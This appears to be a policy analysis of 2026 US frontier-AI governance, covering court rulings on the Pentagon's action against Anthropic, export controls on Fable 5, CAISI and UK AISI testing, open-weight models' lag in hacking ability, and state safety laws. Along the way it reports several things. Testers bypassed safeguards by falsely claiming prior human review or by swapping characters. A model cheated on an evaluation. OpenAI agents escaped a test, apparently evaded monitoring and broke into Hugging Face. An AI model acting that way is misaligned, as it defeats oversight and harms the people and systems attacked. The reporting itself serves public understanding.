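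The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the government on September 25. Its case concerned the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic argued that Congress wrote that law against hostile states and saboteurs. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority held that words such as "manipulate" and "deny" do not imply a bad motive, so the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, warned that this reading makes a contractor a security risk merely for being willing to enforce contract terms that the Pentagon finds too restrictive. CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, shares her view.

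The conflict stems partly from the wording of the two statutes. The one before Lin concerns sabotage by "an adversary", while the one before the D.C. Circuit covers "any person". The courts also disagreed about the Constitution, and the D.C. Circuit gave the Pentagon much more deference than Lin did.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He noted that the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, Lin's ruling covers the wider ban, but the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of the contracts to which the 2018 law applies.

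The administration's allies deny that Commerce acted out of spite in June, and none of this proves that it did. But the designation shows how much damage an official can do with far less than a licensing power. It affected only Anthropic's government and defence business, whereas an official who could refuse a licence to release a model would control its sales to everyone. Even so, the company told Lin that reinstating the measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

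### Would a statute have restrained the government?

A government does not need a registry to forbid a model. In June, Commerce did it with an export law and what Anthropic and Amazon had told officials. But this single case can't show that a registry would be harmless, because we can't tell from it how often officials would step in if they had one.

A registry could make restriction easier by giving officials advance notice of models even when developers would not have volunteered it. A licensing law would go much further. In June Commerce had to send a letter that lawyers attacked, members of Congress questioned and a customer challenged in court. Had Fable needed a licence, officials could have blocked it by leaving the application unanswered. Anthropic would have had no product to withdraw and no angry customers to support it, and few lawyers would have doubted the government's authority.

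On the other side, the Center for American Progress and the Cato Institute argue that a statute could have required reasons, deadlines and appeals, none of which Anthropic had. Lin's ruling gives them some support. Besides the constitutional violations, she found that Hegseth had ignored steps the law required, such as considering less drastic measures and properly briefing Congress. The government admitted procedural errors. Anthropic would have had fewer grounds for winning if Congress had not written those steps into the law.

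The Washington ruling supports the opposite conclusion. Congress passed the law at issue to deal with spies and saboteurs, but two judges let the Pentagon use it against an American company over a contract dispute. A statute protects a developer only to the extent that its definitions are narrow and judges are willing to enforce them when officials cite national security.

A law that only required registration would have changed little in June, because BIS could still have sent the same letter. To restrain the government, Congress would have to limit officials' existing powers, including export controls, and bar officials from using registration to delay a release. Without those limits, a registry would leave officials with every power they used against Anthropic and give them more information to act on.

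## What governments learn from access and whether they can use it

The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June 2026. Its AI testing centre, CAISI, seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and CAISI's director, Chris Fall, had reportedly received a briefing on its abilities, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer found little sign that the tests influenced the decision to restrict the model. Officials can learn a good deal from access to a model, but to use what they learn they also need staff who can interpret the results and someone with authority who will consider them.

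### CAISI's agreements and evaluations

The Biden administration set up the centre in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The centre announced its first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that the centre later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. When Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

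Outsiders can judge only a small part of this work. The main evaluations that CAISI has published since September 2025 are of Chinese open-weight models. The first compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. CAISI ran the models from their weights, not through the companies' online services, so the results don't reflect any filters around the models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the American models were furthest ahead in software engineering and cybersecurity. When testers used publicly known jailbreaks, the DeepSeek models complied with 95 to 100 per cent of harmful requests and the American models with 5 to 12 per cent.

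In April 2026 CAISI judged a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, to be about eight months behind the frontier. A single figure like this can mislead. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, it found that the model matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. GLM-5.2 was thus about six months behind in general but about four months behind in the skill that worried officials most. Its safeguards also did not stop it from helping write code for cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models' safeguards did.

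None of this would appear in a registry, but CAISI needed no agreement to test open-weight models. The agreements matter for unreleased American models, and there is little public evidence about those. One example comes from CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that testers could get past the company's safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed something, or by swapping characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses.

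The record on Fable 5 is harder to interpret. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers thought both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Yet when Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, who had done the analysis behind the export controls, he pointed to CAISI. Both accounts could be true if CAISI considered the underlying model dangerous but its safeguards good. Without CAISI's findings, outsiders can't tell whether BIS followed its advice or ignored it.

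Those findings are unlikely to appear soon. In June officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out Trump's executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal. The GLM-5.2 assessment suggests that the pause had exceptions or began late. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House on June 30 to let CAISI publish again. He argued in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) that open findings help other researchers and warn American businesses away from unsafe Chinese models. In November the Associated Press still reported that the centre had stopped publishing.

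The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims rest entirely on tests by developers or assessors they choose. This overlooks government testing, but while CAISI remains silent, it is nearly true of the evidence American customers can see.

### The British record

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on developers' cooperation and has no regulatory powers, but its results are easier to find than CAISI's. Transformer notes that the technical documents OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Fable and Mythos list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found.

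This comparison favours AISI, though not conclusively. The developers wrote those documents, and CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately or in classified form. AISI also has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, so it ought to find more. Both governments had tested Fable before its release, but Amazon's researchers found the bypass that led to the shutdown.

AISI also seems better connected. It works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, its chief technology officer advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA. AISI can therefore get a worrying result to people who can act on it, at least within Britain. They can do little against an American developer, however, and AISI lost its own access to Fable and Mythos when Commerce imposed the June controls.

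### What would have given warning of Mythos

If the registry that McKernon and colleagues designed had been in place in the United States when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, an entry for the model would have listed its developer, its size and the computing power used to train it. Officials could not have worked out from this how well the model could hack, because no formula converts training compute into hacking skill. There might not have been an entry at all, since developers would file just before public deployment and Anthropic did not plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale.

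The quarterly reports that BIS proposed in 2024 would have given the earliest notice, because they covered planned training runs. If Mythos passed the compute threshold, officials could have known before the run started that a very large model was coming, but no more than that.

Only a test could have revealed the hacking ability, and testers need a model that is at least partly trained. Officials would have received a notice of training earlier, but they would have learned little from it. Notice and testing work best together, because officials who know when a training run will end can have testers ready. Registration at release is the version that has been designed in the most detail, but it would have been the least useful.

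More warning might not have changed much, however. The think tank IFP points out that people had been predicting models with this kind of hacking ability for over a year, but the federal government was still largely unprepared. The White House hurriedly set up a task force. CISA, whose job includes defending critical infrastructure, still did not have access to Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it to its partners.

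### The cryptography disclosure

A more serious discovery tested voluntary disclosure in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models in the preceding months, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch cannot remove them and users have to move to different methods. The companies support a faster switch to "post-quantum" standards, which rest on other mathematics and are unaffected by the findings. Both said they would move their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

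The companies told the US government about the weaknesses before telling the public, and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They wrote that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

Anthropic had been more open about earlier results. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described two attacks that researchers had developed with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other worked against a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected any system in use. That is a sensible test for deciding whether to publish an attack or withhold it, but Anthropic chose the test alone.

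*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI since the summer about unexpectedly fast progress in cryptography research. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarised a New York Times report that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to halt this research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. VandeHei also reported a request to pause, but wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

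On December 8 the NSA disputed these reports, saying it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). The companies' statement did not mention a pause, but it cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies seem to have been responding to someone who had proposed a slowdown.

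This is the best case so far for supporters of voluntary disclosure. At least three competing companies told officials about a dangerous finding, and it stayed secret for months. The NSA had, and used, the expertise to understand it. On December 2 the agency called for encryption upgrades to be sped up immediately, and eight large technology companies backed the call. The public messages were muddled because the NSA and two other federal offices also had to deny an "immediate and widespread threat" that day, as *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounted. But defenders got a warning before any publicly known attack.

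A registry would not have helped here, and a reporting duty might also have missed the discovery. Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report accidents, near misses and test results. New mathematics is not an accident, and it counts as a test result only if the test was about cryptography. Legislators who want to be sure of hearing about the next such discovery would have to name this kind of discovery in the duty.

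The case is weaker evidence of how a developer would handle findings that embarrass it. Anthropic and OpenAI found these weaknesses in other people's cryptography, which advertised how capable their models were, and both companies also depend on encryption. They had far less reason to stay silent than a company that discovers a fault in its own model a week before launch. Outsiders also cannot check the claim that the companies reported the weaknesses "promptly", because they have not said when they found them. A statute could set a deadline for reporting and penalise a company that missed it.

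If the NSA did ask for a pause, the request could also affect what companies tell it in future. A developer that expects restrictions to follow has a reason to report less or to avoid looking in the first place. A legal duty to report could address the underreporting but not the failure to look. An American duty also would not apply to foreign laboratories, which the companies hint in their statement may make the same discoveries.

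### Money, staff and divided responsibility

CAISI's often-quoted budget of $15 million consists of a $10 million appropriation for the 2026 financial year and half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The loan period ended with September. In November the Associated Press gave the centre's allocation as $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, in a story carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate,

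$15,000,000 ÷ $350,000 ≈ 43 people

and that leaves nothing for computing power or outside experts.

IFP estimates that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million a year, and that one able to do everything the administration has assigned to it would cost at least $84 million. The larger sum includes $24.6 million for developing tests and standards and $13.7 million for monitoring the field and running the tests. IFP based its figures partly on interviews with evaluation organisations, which might gain from a bigger public programme. Still, $84 million is close to what Britain spends. The president requested $27 million for 2027, but officials had prepared that request before Mythos. Sexton wants at least $100 million.

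Money would not fix the centre's lack of authority. Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, but nobody in the government or at the companies is legally required to listen to it. It has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His replacement, Fall, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The administration has also renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

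Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or suppress the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it attention and money. Both sides can cite the events of June, when CAISI had the test results and the president's advisers made the decision.

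The NSA has the resources that CAISI lacks. According to the Office of Senator Ted Budd, Trump's June order has the NSA set the threshold for covered models together with the Treasury and CISA, and the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. VandeHei considers the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models for dangerous uses. He also reports that it examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He doesn't name them, so the claim can't be checked.

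Relying on the NSA has drawbacks. Its expertise is in hacking and codes, while tests for biological weapons need specialists from elsewhere, such as the Department of Energy. Its results are usually classified, so they are of little use to a hospital choosing a model. It also breaks foreign codes, which gives it a reason to keep some weaknesses secret. It chose to warn people in December, but a civilian tester would not face that conflict. Budd proposes that the NSA and CAISI work together, with CAISI publishing what it can, which would make use of both agencies.

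Even a well-funded tester needs some way to decide how bad a result is. In June Anthropic wrote that governments had no agreed standard for when a jailbreak should prompt them to act. The common scale it is drafting with other companies would score a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, can already do
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
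- how much skilled effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it.

The scale would have clarified the June dispute over Amazon's jailbreak. Anthropic's evidence that weaker models could do the same work implies a low score on the first point. Officials who feared that the technique would unlock much more were in effect giving it a high score on the second point, and would have had to produce evidence for that. But companies with models to sell are writing the scale, which is its weakness. CAISI would be a natural body to write or approve the scale if it had the staff.

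### Guarding what the government holds

A thief who broke into a registry might learn a company's training plans and the location of its data centres. Stolen test reports would be more dangerous, because they can include working jailbreaks. Losing the models themselves would be worst, especially the versions with reduced safeguards that developers give CAISI, because a criminal who obtained one with no safeguards would not need a jailbreak.

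Intelligence agencies are also vulnerable to theft. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that experts widely attribute to the NSA, and attackers soon used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across Britain. Developers can be robbed as well, as the officials worried about China recognised, but each copy held elsewhere gives thieves another target.

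The simplest protection is to collect less. A registry can hold only descriptions of models, and testers can often use a model on the developer's computers, so the weights never move. But the developer may then be able to see what the testers ask, and officials cannot put classified questions about weapons to a model on an ordinary company server. For such tests, the government needs either its own secure facility or a sealed-off one at the company.

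The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged CAISI with a dedicated high-security computing facility. The enlarged center would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up, which is 10 to 18 times CAISI's $15 million budget, and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. At its present size, CAISI would do better to leave the weights with the developers. A law that let officials demand copies, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would, should fund the secure facility before the first copy arrives.

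## Whether controls keep capability from rivals

An export control on a model helps only if the foreigners it excludes cannot soon get something as good elsewhere. When the Commerce Department cut foreigners off from Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic responded that weaker models, including a Chinese model that anyone could download, found the same vulnerabilities. Four days after Commerce's letter, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged probably the most capable open-weight model yet. It was still well behind the best American models. A control's effect depends on how long the American lead lasts and whether foreigners can use the American models despite the control.

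### How far behind the open models are

Testers usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. They score an open-weight model on a set of tasks and find when the best closed models first did as well. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, used two kinds of task. On 70 short hacking problems, GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. The other kind was an attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the network result less because it has few such simulations. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

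The most recent figure, from October, comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which used a hacking index compiled by the research group Epoch AI to rate Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in visual and spatial reasoning, which Epoch tested with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Skill | Months behind |
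|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best available since January | General index | 4 on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Almost 7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Leading open models | Furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 |

Epoch AI and AISI use different tasks, so the October figure does not prove that the hacking gap has widened since July. The same number of months can also represent different gains in capability. The average gap of four months that Epoch found in May equaled eight points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

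The gap varies considerably by skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 98.6 per cent on a set of school mathematics competition problems, against 99.5 for Mythos Preview. These scores show little about the gap because the problems were too easy for both models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Mythos Preview 57.

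Public tests probably make open models look better than they are, perhaps because developers have seen the questions. When CAISI ran a public test of software repair, GLM-5.2 scored 75 per cent and Mythos Preview scored 90. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting a program in another language, they scored 42 and 80. *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that some private testers rent open models from outside hosts who may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers.

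Until recently, the clearest American advantage was in building a complete attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched on July 16, took over the target program in none of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. Kimi K3 finished the 32-step network attack in one of ten attempts, though that network has no defenders and sets off no alarms.

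GLM-5.3 came closer. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, a competitor of the model's developer, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete exploits without help, which they say Mythos Preview was the first model to do. If Barry's six to seven months are counted back from GLM-5.3's release in August, the model is at the level of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Both findings could be right if GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work as Mythos Preview but less reliably. Its scores also need to be read with some care, because Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, describes tests by the security company Irregular in which the model carried out multistage attacks but broke its instructions in a separate evaluation.

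A lag of six or seven months is still substantial. If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds for hacking, which is uncertain, the closed models can handle tasks 3.2 to 3.8 times as long:

2^(6 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.2 and 2^(7 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.8

However, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the models' maximum capability. A criminal abroad with a Fable subscription would have to get past Anthropic's classifiers. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, and anyone who has the weights can train the model to stop refusing. GLM-5.3 may well be more useful to that criminal, even though it is the weaker model. The case for a control is stronger for Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, and strongest for the weights themselves.

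### What a few months are worth to defenders

Installing the fix for a flaw protects a company from that flaw even if attackers later get a model that could have found it. Organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Any software that they and their users have not repaired is protected only until attackers get a comparable model. That took about four months if GLM-5.3 counts as comparable, and longer if it does not.

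Repairs can also help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this on Firefox. Its developer, Mozilla, publishes code changes before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. Opening a web page would have been enough to let the attacker read a victim's files and steal saved passwords. Anthropic ran similar experiments with Mythos Preview, which turned 8 of 18 Firefox patches into working attacks. It also worked from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source code is secret, and built 8 attacks that took full control of a computer. Few people used to have the skill to turn a patch into an attack, which gave everyone else time to update.

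The head start in 2026 came from Anthropic's decision to limit access in April, before Commerce restricted anything. The June order then took the models away from defenders, including Britain's AISI and Anthropic's overseas partners. Banks in Frankfurt and New York run much the same software, so an attack that works on one will often work on the other. A control that shuts out allied defenders therefore wastes part of the head start it provides.

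### Ways round a control

The easiest way around export controls is to download an open model. American export rules do not normally cover published weights, and Commerce cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing its own. Z.ai showed some caution with GLM-5.3 by giving selected security partners access in a controlled setting, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But once the weights were public, it could not control what anyone did with them.

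Attackers have begun to use freely available AI. In August, researchers at the cybersecurity company Dream found that someone had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, Axios reported.

Price helps explain the appeal of open models. AISI estimates that one long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

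Foreigners can also use closed models through intermediaries. A nationality rule does little to stop a reseller who opens an account in an acceptable name.

Distillation gives a rival some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. On July 22 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, accused Moonshot of building a platform for "large scale distillation against U.S. models", including Fable, to make Kimi K3 (quoted in Quartz, 2026). He also said that Moonshot had gained access to banned Nvidia chips in Thailand (The Next Web, *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*). Anthropic had offered Fable to the public for less than three weeks in total before Kimi K3 came out, so if Fable was an important source, Moonshot worked fast.

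The test results are consistent with the accusation but don't prove it. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 is strong in general skills but weak at building exploits because Anthropic's classifiers block answers about advanced hacking, so a distiller could not collect them. If so, the classifiers protected the most dangerous ability better than a nationality rule would have, but only briefly. GLM-5.3 could build exploits a month later, and Axios reports that Chinese laboratories are training their open models specifically for such work.

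A rival that stole a model's weights would have its full capabilities without needing to distil it. Theft is also the route whose scale is hardest to judge, because a successful thief has good reason to keep quiet and the victim may never notice.

David Sacks, the president's adviser, concluded from Kimi K3's performance that restrictions would make the United States lose the AI race. He wrote that other countries "won't play by our rules" while the United States slows itself down, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Chinese developers kept releasing models while American developers waited for officials. But if Kratsios is right, Moonshot needed American chips and an American model to catch up, which is a reason to enforce controls on both.

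### The exemption for open models

The August framework for reviewing models before release reportedly exempts open models. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) attributed this to three unnamed people familiar with the policy and noted that open models did not yet match the top American ones. About a week later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. In Z.ai's own tests, it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 at finding known vulnerabilities and trailed only those two at exploiting them.

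Including open models in the framework would not have let officials block GLM-5.3. The framework is voluntary, and a Beijing company has little reason to hand an unreleased model to the NSA. Officials can still test open models despite the exemption. CAISI finished testing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after its release. CAISI and AISI were able to publish results on Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot's planned release of the weights because Moonshot had offered the model online first.

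The exemption matters more for American developers of open models, who might cooperate. A company that finds a serious problem in a closed model after launch can add a safeguard or withdraw the model, whereas the developer of an open model can act only before release. An open model near the frontier therefore needs review more than a closed one does, yet the exemption lets it skip review. An open model well behind the frontier adds less danger, since attackers can already download something similar. The Diffusion Rule of 2025 rested on the same reasoning.

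The administration has other reasons not to restrict open models. In the week it accused Moonshot, it praised legitimate distillation for making smaller, more efficient models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Defenders also use open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* recounts that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 while fighting off OpenAI's agents in July. A critic quoted in the article replies that a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

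### Allies and foreign customers

After the June shutdown, European and Canadian leaders publicly worried about depending on American models, and lawyers told companies to prepare for another loss of access. HSF Kramer said that multinationals' American staff might be allowed to use a model but not to share it with foreign colleagues. The risk consultancy RANE warned that the limits on Anthropic and OpenAI could shift foreign sales to Chinese competitors.

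In September the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, joined other industry groups in opposing a bill to require location tracking in exported chips. In a letter quoted in Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), they argued that even the appearance of tighter government control does harm because it suggests to foreigners that American products "cannot be trusted". They were lobbying about hardware, but a foreign customer who lost access to Fable overnight could draw the same conclusion.

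There is little evidence that customers switched. ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reports that by the end of June GLM-5.2 was among the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, which offers more than 400. It had been out for only two weeks, and Fable was offline for nearly all of that time. But GLM-5.2 also cost roughly half as much to run as its American rivals, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), and cheap Chinese models were winning customers inside the United States as well. The ranking doesn't show whether customers chose GLM-5.2 because they feared another shutdown or because it was cheaper. Answering that would require figures on each country's use of American models before and after June 12.

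Switching to an open model has at least become easier. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in August that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that built Anthropic's business. A foreign company that switches loses some capability, and may lose more each time the closed developers move ahead. Anthropic did so when Claude Fable 5.2 set a record on Epoch's index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). In return, the company gets a model it can run on its own machines, which neither the US government nor the developer can shut off.

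## Reporting and outside audits set by statute

The compromise with the most support in American legislatures requires large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and, in some versions, admit outside auditors, but lets them release models without permission. Unlike export controls, these laws give officials information about a developer's next model, but they cannot keep a model from foreigners. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws, and members of both parties in Congress have been drafting a federal one since June 2026.

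### California, New York and Illinois

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, then introduced a lighter bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of nine schemes for governing frontier models, found that across the states the strictest bills failed, while those that resembled what companies already did became law.

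SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of any size must publish a report on such a model when they release it. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which is a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A risk is catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, the framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights, and the developer must update it every year.

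Developers must report serious incidents to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that large developers must also send that office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use in-house.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, once applied to developers that had spent $100 million on compute. As amended, it determines which developers are covered by their revenue, as California does. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that New York and Illinois give developers only 72 hours to report an incident and can fine them up to $3 million for repeated violations. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 per cent of the yearly revenue of the smallest company it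 treats as large.

Of the three state laws, only Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits. The California and New York bills also included outside checks, but legislators removed them before the governors signed. New York and Illinois also require large developers to keep current filings with the state on their ownership and business. These filings are the closest thing to registration in American AI law, though they describe the company and not its models.

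### California's first year

SB 53 has the longest record of the three, though it is still thin. Americans for Responsible Innovation warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions, because the law has no systematic way to check compliance. The first known allegation did come from outside the government. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which the company denied (Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*, 2026).

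The break-in at Hugging Face in July was a harder case for SB 53. Under the law, as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a developer must report the loss of control of a model or the theft of its weights only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody in the break-in. OpenAI would still have had to report it if the agents had deceived the company to evade monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, but it could easily argue that they had not. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) present incident reports as a way to monitor AI after deployment, but these agents escaped during a test.

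Reports under SB 53 are confidential, so OpenAI may have filed one anyway, but other states would not have received it. A coalition of 15 states demanded information from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California sued OpenAI on November 16. Johnson (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that the suit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations.

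The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites unfair-competition and nuisance law on its first page, not SB 53. It alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and that OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of escape. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If so, a shorter reporting deadline would not have warned officials earlier, because the deadline runs from when the developer notices the attack. Better monitoring inside the company would have done more to get them an earlier warning.

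Supporters of the law describe it as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, accept that California must still make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Some of the writers have since joined organisations with a stake in the law, including Cuéllar at Anthropic and Michael Chen at the state office that receives the reports. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Support from a free-market think tank, which also published Lyons's attack on government vetting, helps explain why this approach has passed where others failed.

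### The Great American AI Act

In early June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft that would bring much of the state approach into federal law. The draft kept California's 15-day deadline but dropped the requirement that an incident cause actual harm. A violation could cost a developer up to $1 million a day.

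The draft's main addition was the independent verification organization, or IVO, a private auditor licensed by CAISI. Each developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to hire one within a year, and again every six months. The auditor would judge whether the developer was following its safety plan and whether the plan was good enough. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office puts CAISI's proposed budget at $100 million a year for three years, ten times its 2026 appropriation.

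In exchange, the draft would have barred states for three years from specifically regulating the development of AI models, though they could still have regulated how people use or deploy AI. Displacing state law with federal law is called preemption. Future of Privacy Forum expected the bar to affect SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 most. Trahan's office said the bar would also displace AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

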